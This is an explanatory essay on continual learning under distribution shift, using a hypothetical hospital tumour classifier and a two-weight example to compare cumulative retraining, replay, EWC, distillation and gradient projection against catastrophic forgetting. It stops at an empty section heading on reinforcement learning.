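# Continual learning and robustness to distribution shift: does retraining on accumulated data help?

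## Distribution shift and the case for retraining on accumulated data

Continual learning is the study of how to update a model on data that arrive in sequence while keeping the abilities it already has. Developers need it because conditions change after a model is trained. In medicine, for example, hospitals buy new scanners, patient populations age, and new diseases appear. The usual remedy is to retrain the model as new data come in, often on everything collected so far. It is hard to tell whether this prepares the model for later changes, because a model can perform well under every recorded condition and still fail under a new one.

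Suppose a group of hospitals runs a classifier that predicts whether a small image of lymph-node tissue contains tumour, and each year one more hospital joins and contributes labelled images. The yearly schedule is hypothetical, but the task is a real one from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that face real-world changes in data. The benchmark for this task, Camelyon17-WILDS, has images from five hospitals, some of which supply no training data. Half of the images contain tumour, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a standard image network trained on three of the hospitals correctly classified 96.6 per cent of held-back images from those hospitals, but only 78.7 and 67.3 per cent of images from the other two, although the task was the same. *WILDS* attributes losses of this sort to differences in how hospitals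 collect and process their data.

### Domains and kinds of shift

Here x is an image and y is its label, tumour or no tumour. Every source of data has a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of image and label. The training distribution is the one that produced the training examples. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines a domain as data sampled from one such distribution, such as data from one hospital, one camera or one year. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of the data on which people use the model. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they do not.

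Distribution shift does damage because ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average error on the pooled training examples. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that this usually works because, with enough examples, the average error in the sample converges on the expected error in the distribution that produced it. The guarantee covers only that distribution, so a million more images from the first three hospitals would give a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy at those hospitals but no comparable guarantee for a fourth.

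The joint distribution P(x, y) factors as either P(x)P(y|x) or P(y)P(x|y). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) uses these factors to distinguish three kinds of shift.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a hospital may use a different make of scanner, which changes the colours and sharpness of its images but not whether they show a tumour. This can still reduce a model's accuracy because the model learns from a finite sample. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that training may favour a simple rule that works where training images are plentiful and fails where they are rare.

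In prior probability shift, the label frequencies, P(y), change while the appearance of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. Label frequencies can differ greatly between sites. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 cases from Emory University were malignant, compared with 36 of 78 in the test set from Duke and 447 of 449 in a collection from the company iCAD. (The sites also differed in other ways, including the ages of their patients.) *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that P(y|x), the probability of each label given an image, can change even when P(x|y) does not. Suppose a visual feature is twice as common in malignant masses as in benign ones at every site. By Bayes' rule, 42 per cent of the masses with that feature would be malignant at Emory and 63 per cent at Duke, so a model with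 well-calibrated probabilities at Duke would overstate the risk at Emory.

Concept shift occurs when the correct label for the same image changes. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of patchy, hazy areas on chest X-rays that a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

The remedy depends on the kind of shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, explain that a developer who knows the new label frequencies can correct for them by reweighting the training examples, without new images. For concept shift, however, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes that a further phase of learning is needed, possibly with new labelled examples. Real cases also tend to combine several kinds of shift. Castro and colleagues describe a prostate-cancer model trained on scans from a high-resolution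 research scanner, mostly of younger men, but used on older patients' scans from ordinary scanners. Image quality and anatomy shift together, and the model may learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

The yearly tissue classifier faces two kinds of shift, because a new hospital differs from the old ones and the old ones change over time. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, call these setting drift and temporal drift. They work on retinal scans, where very small changes can trigger drift. When they exported the same scan in three file formats, the pixels differed slightly, and in one version the model's outline of the retina broke into pieces.

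### Three tests that are easy to confuse

Suppose the fifth hospital has just joined and the operators have updated the classifier. They could test it on earlier data, using fresh images from hospitals one to four; a sharp drop in accuracy there is called catastrophic forgetting. They could test it on current data, using fresh images from hospital five. Or they could test it on an unseen domain, using images from a sixth hospital that has contributed nothing, or images from next year. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) score all three separately in *DEJA VU*. They are most concerned about the "Unfamiliar Period", the time before and during training on a new domain, when the model is already in use there. Their example is a lung-imaging model that was trained on scans from the Alpha variant of COVID-19 and is in use when Delta or Omicron appears.

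For the main question, only accuracy on unseen domains measures OOD robustness, and much continual-learning research does not measure this. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, continual learning trains and tests on the same domains, which arrive one after another. Domain generalisation, a neighbouring field, trains on several domains and tests on one from which no training data were available. A near-perfect score on earlier data is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do at hospital six.

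The names of metrics do not always make clear whether a test domain is new to the model. *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning* (2025) trains a model on a series of tasks, each with its own classes and with training images from a single domain. Its "out-domain accuracy" tests every task on the other domains in the series, which the model may well have seen while learning a different task. Its "unseen-domain accuracy" uses a domain absent from the whole series. Only one dataset in the benchmark has such a domain, which is one of that dataset's eleven.

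The measured benefit of continual learning can depend on the test data, as a large hospital study illustrates. The study covered 2,313 patients at 23 hospitals in 12 countries, and its model estimates from a chest X-ray how far the tip of a breathing tube lies from the point where the windpipe divides. According to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025), the original model was off by 16.39 mm on average. Fine-tuning on the local hospital's images alone cut the error to 12.49 mm, and training at one hospital after another cut it to 10.58 mm, with only about 50 images from each. The newsletter Doctor Penguin, in *Week 262*, reports that the error fell steadily as more hospitals took part. This is good evidence that images from earlier hospitals help at the next one. But the newsletter also says the model trained at each new hospital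 before being used there. If so, 10.58 mm is a result on current data, and the error might differ at a hospital that had supplied no images.

There is also no reason to expect one model to perform best on every test. *Complementary Domain Adaptation and Generalization for Unsupervised Continual Domain Shift Learning* (2023) points out that if the current domain is very different from the others, the model that fits it best may fit the others poorly.

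### Four policies for a model in use

Call the images that arrive in year t D(t). The operators of the tissue classifier have four broad choices.

| Policy | What happens in year t | What the operators must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | Only the model |
| Sequential fine-tuning | The latest model trains further on D(t) alone | The latest model |
| Continual learning | The latest model trains further on D(t), with some safeguard for earlier abilities | The latest model and, for some methods, a sample of old data |
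| Cumulative retraining | Training on D(1) to D(t) together, from scratch or from the latest model | All data ever collected |

A frozen model is cheap and predictable, but it becomes outdated. Ong and colleagues conclude that all medical models need some form of retraining to remain useful and safe. Sequential fine-tuning needs the least storage because old images don't have to be kept, but it does nothing to protect what the model learned before. The method in the breathing-tube study is called continual learning, but the model moves from hospital to hospital and trains on each one's images in turn, which is closer to the table's description of sequential fine-tuning.

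Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning without Continual Training*, list several safeguards that turn sequential fine-tuning into continual learning: penalties on changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data, replay (mixing old examples into training on the new), and extra parameters for new material. Their own method falls between the policies because it freezes the parameters but keeps accumulating data. They train a model once, and from then on only add labelled examples to a memory that the model consults for each prediction.

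Cumulative retraining is the simplest policy to describe, but it is often the hardest to carry out. *CARL-CXR* (2026), a paper on chest X-ray models, observes that all earlier data must remain accessible. The storage and computation required also grow with the archive. *UniPrompt-CL* (2025) notes that privacy and institutional rules often prevent hospitals from storing or revisiting past patients' data. Much of the interest in continual learning comes from this restriction, since continual learning offers a way to get some of the benefit of the full archive without keeping it.

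### The case for accumulation

After ten years the tissue classifier has ten hospitals behind it, with their various scanners, stains and patients. It would seem odd if that left it worse prepared for the eleventh hospital than a model trained on the first hospital alone. To turn this intuition into an argument takes four premises:

1. Retention: the updated model still does well on earlier data.
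2. Retained robustness: it still does well on shifted versions of that data.
3. Diversity: data from more domains push learning towards rules that hold in unseen ones.
4. Continuity: future conditions resemble recorded ones.

The argument depends on all four. Retention and retained robustness keep an update from destroying what the model already had. Diversity produces the improvement, and continuity makes it apply to the conditions in which people will use the model.

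Retention is the premise with the most research behind it, and it fails readily when training continues without the old data. *Stable-Drift* (Theofilou, Thota and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in COVID-19 CT scans from a succession of hospitals, where plain fine-tuning on each new hospital's scans lowers the model's accuracy on scans from earlier hospitals.

A model can retain its accuracy on earlier data while losing its robustness to changes in that data. For example, a classifier could still recognise tumours in the first hospital's ordinary images but no longer recognise them when the stain is slightly darker. The usual test on earlier data would miss this loss. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, found this pattern in a robot-control model, which kept its success rate on earlier tasks while its success on altered versions of them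 collapsed.

Diverse training data should make a model less reliant on spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. Dombrowski and colleagues cite pneumonia models that relied on the markers of portable intensive-care X-ray machines, which are a good sign that a patient is seriously ill but don't show what is in the lungs. If the training data also includes a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, this shortcut starts to produce training errors. With enough such hospitals, the model should learn to rely on the lungs instead. Some theory also supports this reasoning. Wang and colleagues review a result, for a particular family of classifiers, that bounds the gap between average error on M training domains and average error over all possible domains. One term in the bound is inversely proportional to the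 square root of M, so quadrupling the number of hospitals halves that term, while quadrupling the images from each hospital leaves it unchanged.

In practice, data from more hospitals can also give a model more shortcuts to learn. If one hospital sends mostly tumours and another mostly healthy tissue, the model can predict the diagnosis by recognising the hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large general-purpose models for tissue images. All ten represented the medical centre so strongly that it was easier to predict than the type of cancer. Their mistakes came from confusing images of different classes from the same centre. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a wider evaluation of 20 models across 34 centres, which also found persistent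 sensitivity to non-biological variation. It also warns that a very large collection may come from a narrow range of institutions. Ten hospitals that use the same scanner and staining protocol provide little more of the relevant variation than one.

The square-root result assumes that past and future domains are drawn from the same population, and no amount of retraining can make that true. Castro and colleagues warn that there are no guarantees for kinds of variation missing from the training data. For example, no archive of chest X-rays from 2018, however large, contained COVID-19 pneumonia. An archive that spans 2020 has a different problem, because it may contain near-identical images under the old label and the new one. Cumulative retraining that weights every year equally will then fit a compromise between the two labels.

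## Catastrophic forgetting and how it is measured

In the 1980s, some neural-network researchers expected the first of the four premises, retention, to hold fairly well. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the effects of a new task's steps on older tasks would mostly cancel out, which would make forgetting mild.

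### How researchers found the effect

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that a network forgot sums it had learned when it trained on new sums. French (1999) describes the experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network first trained on 17 "ones" sums, such as 1 + 5 and 7 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. It then trained on 17 "twos" sums, such as 2 + 5 and 7 + 2. Its score on the ones sums fell from 100 to 20 per cent within five rounds of this training, to 1 per cent after ten, and to zero after 15.

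People also forget, but more slowly than neural networks. In an earlier experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for example) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the original pairs faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a version of this task. After as much new training as it took for people to forget about half of the original pairs, the network produced almost none of them. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic because of this contrast with human memory.

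Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, trained networks on items one after another and then tested how well their output separated those items from new ones. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as training moved on to others. More training did not reliably improve the separation between old and new items, and sometimes made it worse. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network with some memories learned beforehand, but none solved these problems.

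Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same small network can learn both tasks if training mixes their examples together. The network therefore has enough capacity for both tasks, but training on one after the other fails to find weights that handle both. French attributes the problem to storing everything in a single set of weights. Adding an entry to a lookup table leaves the other entries unchanged, but the table can't answer a sum that isn't in it. A network can generalise to new sums because all its sums share weights, which is also why changing the weights to fix one answer can spoil another.

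This makes forgetting hard to remove without side effects. Some early remedies reduced forgetting by giving different items more separate internal representations. According to French, this separation also made the network do worse on new examples in some highly structured domains. This complicates the case for accumulation, because better retention can come with worse generalisation.

French also describes a more hopeful result from McRae and Hetherington, who first trained a network on a random sample of material with strong regularities. Later training then caused no catastrophic forgetting, probably because the new examples closely resembled ones the network had already learned. Today's language models start from far broader training, but it does not always protect them. In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Liu, Tan and colleagues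 (2026) fine-tuned two models with about three billion parameters each on algebra, then counting and probability, then geometry, then intermediate algebra. The average drop from best to final score on the first three subjects was 42.41 percentage points for a Qwen model and 4.39 for a Llama model, so one model's results may be a poor guide to another's, even when the training data are the same.

### Stability and plasticity

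A model needs stability to avoid forgetting what it has learned and plasticity to learn something new, and measures that increase one tend to reduce the other. Suppose the operators of the tissue classifier penalise changes to the weights that matter for hospitals one to four. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) explain in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* that a heavy penalty of this kind reduces forgetting but makes the model less able to learn a new task, which they call intransigence. With a light penalty, the model learns hospital five well but forgets the other four.

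A frozen model is completely stable, while sequential fine-tuning favors plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, almost entirely. Training on a long series of tasks can itself reduce a network's plasticity.

### Three settings

How much a model forgets also depends on what it has to do at test time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish three settings in *Three types of incremental learning* and illustrate them with Split MNIST, in which a model learns the ten handwritten digits in five successive pairs.

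In task-incremental learning, every test input comes with the identity of its task. If the task is to tell 2s from 3s, the model only has to choose between those two digits. In domain-incremental learning, the question stays the same, such as whether a digit is even or odd, but the inputs change, and the model isn't given the domain of each input. In class-incremental learning, the list of possible answers grows, so by the end the model has to choose among all ten digits.

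The researchers ran the same comparison on Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of photographed objects into ten groups of ten. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over all groups, for a network trained on one group after another with no safeguard against forgetting, and for a network trained on all groups together.

| Setting | Digits, in sequence | Digits, together | Objects, in sequence | Objects, together |
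|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 84.3% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 78.8% |
| Domain-incremental | 60.1% | 98.6% | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Class-incremental | 19.9% | 98.2% | 7.7% | 49.8% |

The low scores on digits are close to what total forgetting would produce. In the class-incremental setting, a network that recognised only the last two of the ten digits would score about 20 per cent. In the domain-incremental setting, a network that was always right about the last pair and guessed on the other four pairs would score 60 per cent.

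The tissue classifier belongs to the domain-incremental setting because its task is the same at every hospital. If each image came with the name of its hospital, the operators could avoid forgetting by keeping a separate model for each hospital, but they would have no model for hospital six. In the domain-incremental setting, one model has to serve all the hospitals, which at least gives it a chance of working at a new one.

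van de Ven and colleagues say that this may be the least studied of the three settings. Most benchmarks come from splitting an image collection by class, which suits the other two better. A method can therefore earn a good reputation for preventing forgetting on tests that do not look much like the hospital problem.

Most benchmarks also switch from one task to the next at a clear boundary. In a hospital network, a new hospital may join on a known date, but hospital two may replace its scanners over several months. In their 2024 review, van de Ven and colleagues call learning under gradual change task-free continual learning, and note that some methods need clear boundaries to work.

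### A two-task example

Remembering old data can help a model on an input it never saw in training, as an example with two weights shows. The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, and the true rule is x1 − x2, so the correct weights are (1, −1). Task A consists of the input (1, 0) with target 1, and task B of the input (1, 1) with target 0. The input (0, 1), whose correct output is −1, never appears in training.

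Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent on the squared error. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. In task A, x2 is zero, so only w1 changes, and it rises to 1. The model then predicts 1 for task B, where the target is 0. Both inputs in task B are 1, so both weights fall by the same amount, 0.5, until they sum to zero at (0.5, −0.5). Task B's data doesn't require w1 to stay at 1, and the model's prediction for task A drops from 1 to 0.5.

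| Training data | Weights | Answer to A (target 1) | Answer to B (target 0) | Answer to unseen input (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, then B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A and B together | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Task B requires only that the two weights add up to zero, which is true of (0.5, −0.5), (3, −3) and infinitely many other pairs. Gradient descent stops at the pair nearest to where it started. Task A requires w1 to equal 1, so only (1, −1) satisfies both tasks. The model needs the correct w2 to get the unseen input right, and it can learn w2 from task B only if it keeps the correct w1 from task A, which the sequential model did not.

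Even so, the sequential model has a lower error on the unseen input than the model trained only on A (0.5 instead of 1), although its answer to A is worse. Worse performance on old data therefore does not by itself mean that an update has made a model worse on unseen data.

The example also favours memory, mainly because one rule covers all three inputs. If the right answer for (0, 1) were 1 instead of −1, the model that remembered everything would be off by 2 and the one that forgot by only 1.5. Memory also helps here because the two tasks carry different information. If task B had instead been the input (2, 0) with target 2, both tasks would depend only on w1. The model would remember task A perfectly and still predict 0 for the unseen input, because nothing in training would have changed w2. Data from ten hospitals with the same scanner pose a similar problem, because they don't show how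 images differ between scanners.

Finally, the example has two weights and two exact requirements, so only one solution fits the data. An image network has so many weights that very different settings can fit every recorded image. Even a network that forgot nothing in the archive could therefore have learned any of many rules, and these could give different predictions for images from the next hospital.

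### The accuracy matrix

In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) track what a model gains and loses by testing it on every task after each stage of training. They record the results in a matrix R, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The matrix below is an invented example for a tissue classifier trained on data from three hospitals in turn.

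| | Test on hospital 1 | Test on hospital 2 | Test on hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After hospital 1 | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| After hospital 2 | 92% | 88% | 66% |
| After hospital 3 | 80% | 82% | 94% |

The diagonal entries, from 90 to 94, give accuracy on current data. Entries below the diagonal are for earlier hospitals, and entries above it are for hospitals that have not yet supplied images. Four measures summarise the matrix. In their definitions, T is the number of tasks and b(j) is the accuracy on task j before any training, here taken to be 50 per cent.

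| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Mean of R(T, j) over all tasks | (80 + 82 + 94) / 3 = 85.3 |
| Backward transfer | Mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over all tasks but the last | (−10 − 6) / 2 = −8 |
| Forgetting | Mean of the best earlier R(i, j) minus R(T, j), over all tasks but the last | (12 + 6) / 2 = 9 |
| Forward transfer | Mean of R(j − 1, j) − b(j) over all tasks but the first | (20 + 16) / 2 = 18 |

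Forgetting and backward transfer differ here because of hospital one. The model's score on hospital one rose from 90 to 92 after training on hospital two, then fell to 80. Backward transfer measures the change from 90, while forgetting measures the drop from 92. Chaudhry and colleagues, who proposed the forgetting measure, prefer to use the best earlier score because the result would otherwise leave out the temporary gain.

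The choice of reference point can greatly affect how much forgetting is measured. The Qwen model's average drop of 42.41 points is also measured from its best scores. Measured from its scores before any of the mathematics training, its average loss on the same three subjects is only about 10 points, based on Liu and colleagues' figures.

A low forgetting score can also mean that a model had little to forget. Suppose the operators freeze the classifier after hospital one. Every row of its matrix is then 90, 70 and 60. Its forgetting score is zero, lower than the updated model's 9, but its average accuracy is only 73.3 per cent, and it trails the updated model by 34 points at hospital three.

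In an experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, a network learned 20 tasks in turn, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. Backward transfer was −8 points with one pass through each task's data and −40 points with five. The network forgot less with one pass, but it also learned less, since the published averages imply that its accuracy on a task straight after training on it was about 61 per cent with one pass and 81 per cent with five. Giving each task its own small network removed forgetting entirely, but with one pass, average accuracy was only 56 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a single network trained on all the tasks mixed together.

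Average accuracy alone is also insufficient, because it can't distinguish forgetting an old task from failing to learn a new one. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 0 per cent on an old task and 100 per cent on a new one, and another that does the reverse, so that both average 50 per cent. To separate such cases, Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence. They train a reference model on all the data so far and calculate how far the continual learner's accuracy on the newest task falls below the reference model's. If the reference model scored 95 per cent at hospital three, intransigence would be 1 point for the updated classifier and 35 for the frozen one.

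The entries above the diagonal measure accuracy on unseen hospitals. Forward transfer summarises some of them, but its baseline is an untrained model, so a positive value is easy to achieve. The frozen classifier scores 15, close to the updated model's 18. The column for hospital three is more informative, because it shows that adding data from hospital two raised accuracy from 60 to 66 per cent before hospital three had supplied any images.

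Researchers also use "forward transfer" to mean how much earlier training helps a model learn a later task. The breathing-tube study may have measured forward transfer in this sense. A model that learns quickly at hospital six could still do badly there before it has trained on that hospital's data.

Chaudhry and colleagues evaluate past and present tasks in the hope that the results will carry over to future ones, but the definitions don't guarantee this. The matrix also omits what matters most to the operators, which is how the final model performs at an unseen hospital. All three hospitals have supplied training images by the last row.

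## Methods for learning from new data without forgetting

In the two-weight example, training on task B moved w1 away from its correct value because task B's data did not require w1 to stay there. Continual-learning methods compensate for the missing old data by replaying a sample of old examples, penalizing changes to the model, limiting the direction of each update, or giving the new task separate weights. These methods protect what the model does on earlier data but don't directly optimize for performance at a hospital that has sent no images, so any gain there is a side effect.

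### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into training on new ones. The operators of the tissue classifier would keep a buffer, a limited store of images from earlier hospitals, and minimise

L = (1 − α) × L(new images) + α × L(buffer),

where L is the average error and α is the mixing ratio, the share of the weight that goes to old images. In the two-weight example, a buffer with task A's single example is enough. Any α between 0 and 1 leads to (1, −1), because no other weights fit both tasks.

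The ratio matters more when old and new data conflict, as with the chest X-rays whose correct label changed in 2020. The usual classification loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each label equals its share of the weight. If α is 0.3, a model that minimises this loss would give the outdated label a probability of 30 per cent.

The operators also have to choose which images to keep. In reservoir sampling, the first m images fill the buffer. After that, the nth image enters with probability m/n and replaces a randomly chosen stored image. Every image seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer, and the operators don't need to know where one hospital's data end and the next hospital's begin. However, hospitals that send more images take up more of the buffer. If hospital one has sent 90,000 images and hospital two 10,000, a buffer of 1,000 will hold about 100 from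 hospital two. Equal quotas for each hospital would correct this, but the operators would need to know the source of each image. If the buffer is very small, the model also sees the same few images so often that it may memorise them.

Where privacy rules forbid storing patients' images, a second model can generate artificial ones. He, Bai and Yang (2026) note in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* that this generator must also learn incrementally. It can therefore forget too. Once the original images are gone, it has to relearn earlier hospitals' images from its own output, so errors can build up.

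A language model can write its own replay examples. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) store a small number of old prompts and have the latest version of the model answer them. They remove poor answers with a scoring rule and add the rest to the new training data. Replaying low-scoring answers instead worked worse than ordinary replay. They attribute the method's success mainly to using the model's own answers, rather than to the quality of those answers alone. But the low-scoring answers also came from the model, so quality clearly matters too.

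### Penalties on change

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). It penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and its formula comes from Bayes' rule. If w stands for all the weights, then

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) + constant.

The term log p(B | w) measures how well the weights fit task B. The term log p(w | A) is the logarithm of the posterior, the probability of each setting of the weights given task A's data, and it contains everything that training needs to know about task A. Adding it to the training objective for task B would make the old data unnecessary. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so EWC approximates it in three steps:

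1. Let a be the weights after training on task A. These lie at a peak of the posterior, where its slope is zero, so a quadratic curve describes the area nearby. This amounts to treating the posterior as a Gaussian centred on a.
2. For the curvature, use the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities react to small changes in the weights.
3. Keep only the diagonal of F, which gives one importance value F(i) for each weight and ignores interactions between weights.

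Training on task B then minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) × Σ F(i) × (w(i) − a(i))²,

where λ sets the balance between stability and plasticity.

For a linear model with squared error, F(i) is proportional to the average squared value of input i. Task A's input is (1, 0), so w1 has importance 1 and w2 has importance 0. The penalty keeps w1 at 1 but does not restrict w2, which falls to −1. This gives the correct weights (1, −1) for any positive λ.

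*Continual Learning* (2020), a thesis on replay, describes the usual way to calculate F(i), which is to average the squared gradients of the log-probability, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Using the true labels instead can make the penalty disappear. In the thesis's example, the model fits task A perfectly, so all the gradients would be zero. The calculation needn't take much computation, though. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 training images gave a stable estimate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Storage grows with the number of tasks in the version that *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Gaussian Mixture Replay* (2021) describes, because every past task adds its own penalty, with a stored copy of the weights and their importance values. Ten hospitals would mean storing 20 extra numbers for every weight in the network.

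The diagonal approximation can also mislead, as the example shows if the task order is reversed. Both weights start at zero, so the model already gives the correct answer, 0, for task B's input (1, 1). The diagonal approximation gives each weight an importance of 1, but task B requires only that their sum stay at zero. With the full Fisher matrix, the penalty is (λ/2) × (w1 + w2)², which stays at zero if w1 rises while w2 falls by the same amount. Training on task A then reaches (1, −1).

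The diagonal version replaces this penalty with (λ/2) × (w1² + w2²), which penalizes every change. Training on task A ends at w1 = 1/(1 + λ) and w2 = 0. With λ = 1, the model outputs 0.5 on both tasks, but the targets are 1 for task A and 0 for task B. A larger λ reduces the error on task B but increases it on task A, and a smaller λ does the reverse. Because w2 stays at 0 for every λ, the output for the unseen input is always 0 instead of −1.

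Weights in a network interact all the time, so this problem also arises outside contrived cases. Storing the full matrix is impractical, since a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. For diffusion models, a type of image generator, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) approximates the full matrix with a rank-one matrix, which needs only one number per weight but keeps some of the interactions. In the reversed example, the full matrix has rank one, so this approximation would be exact.

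DeepMind (2017) reported that scores on a series of Atari games kept rising over 500 million frames as EWC protected more games. Later work, described below, found that changes in important weights only moderately predict how much a model forgets.

Learning without forgetting, a method from Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem, penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights. Before training on hospital five, the operators run the old model on hospital five's images and record its predictions. They then minimise

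L = L(new labels) + λ × D(old predictions, current predictions),

where D measures the difference between two sets of predictions. Training one model to match the outputs of another is called distillation. It requires no old images, only the old model or its recorded predictions.

The original method gave each task its own output, so the network could preserve its old answers while learning new ones. The tissue classifier has one output for all hospitals, so the old model's mistakes at hospital five would become training targets. The same thing happens in the two-weight example, where the model trained on task A predicts 1 for task B's input, but the correct answer is 0. With λ = 1, training ends at weights (0.75, −0.25), which give a prediction of 0.5 for that input. The penalty reduces forgetting of task A, but the model only half learns task B.

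### Gradient projection

Projection methods change the direction of an update instead of adding a penalty. In the two-weight example, task B pushes both weights down equally, along (−1, −1). Removing the part along task A's input, (1, 0), leaves (0, −1), so only w2 changes, falling until the weights reach (1, −1). Unlike the diagonal penalty, projection also works with the tasks in the opposite order. Removing the part of task A's update along (1, 1) leaves a direction in which w1 rises and w2 falls equally, which again leads to (1, −1).

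Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory (GEM) applies the idea to networks with a buffer of stored examples. At each step it calculates the gradient g on the new data and a gradient g(k) on the stored examples from each earlier task k. If g · g(k) is zero or positive for every earlier task, a small training step using g should not raise the error on any of them, and GEM uses g unchanged. If any product is negative, GEM replaces g with the closest vector whose product with every g(k) is zero or positive. GEM becomes slow as tasks accumulate because it has to calculate a gradient for every earlier task and solve a small optimisation problem to find the replacement.

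A-GEM, a cheaper successor, uses a single gradient r from a random batch of the whole buffer. If g · r is negative, it changes the update to

g′ = g − (g · r / r · r) × r.

This is faster, but it only keeps the average error from rising, so error at hospital one can rise if error at hospitals two to four falls enough to compensate.

Both methods use only the gradients at the current weights, so they can allow some forgetting. After task A in the example, the error on task A and its gradient are both zero, so nothing conflicts with the first step on task B. With a step size of 0.1, that step moves the weights to (0.9, −0.1). Task A then has a gradient that blocks further changes to w1, and training ends at (0.9, −0.9). The projection method that uses task A's input direction avoids this small amount of forgetting, but it can eventually block all learning. After tasks A and B, the two input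 directions cover every possible change to the two weights, so the model could not learn anything from a third task.

### Separate and low-rank parameters

The surest way to keep a model's old answers is to freeze the weights that produce them. Developers can give each task its own weights, or freeze a shared network and train a small set of added weights for each task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of the second approach, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, U and V, to it. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, U and V together have 65,536 trainable weights, compared with 16.8 million weights in W.

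A low rank limits how much the model can change but does not by itself prevent forgetting, because training the same addition on one task after another can overwrite what it learned earlier. Developers can keep one addition per task, or use a variant called O-LoRA, which restricts each new addition to directions that earlier ones did not use. With separate additions, the system has to select which one to apply, and, as with separate models, none is trained for a sixth hospital.

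He et al. analyse how much of a model to leave trainable, using linear models with a fixed total number of weights, some of which are shared between tasks and frozen after the first task. When there are more trainable weights than new examples, their formula shows forgetting becoming very large as the number of trainable weights falls towards the number of examples. Making too many weights trainable is also harmful, because fewer remain for shared knowledge. Freezing causes less forgetting than retraining everything when the tasks need similar weights, which suggests that it suits data from a new hospital better than an entirely new kind of image.

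The table compares the methods on the two-weight example, with task A first.

| Method | Final weights | Answer to A (target 1) | Answer to B (target 0) | Answer to unseen input (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Replay | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| EWC | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Learning without forgetting, λ = 1 | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
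| Projection away from A's input | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| GEM, step size 0.1 | (0.9, −0.9) | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Separate weights for each task | (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 or −0.5 |

Keeping separate weights for each task gives perfect answers on both tasks but does no better on the unseen input than training with no safeguard against forgetting, because neither set of weights combines information from both tasks. Replay, EWC and projection get the unseen input right only because tasks A and B together determine w2.

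### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

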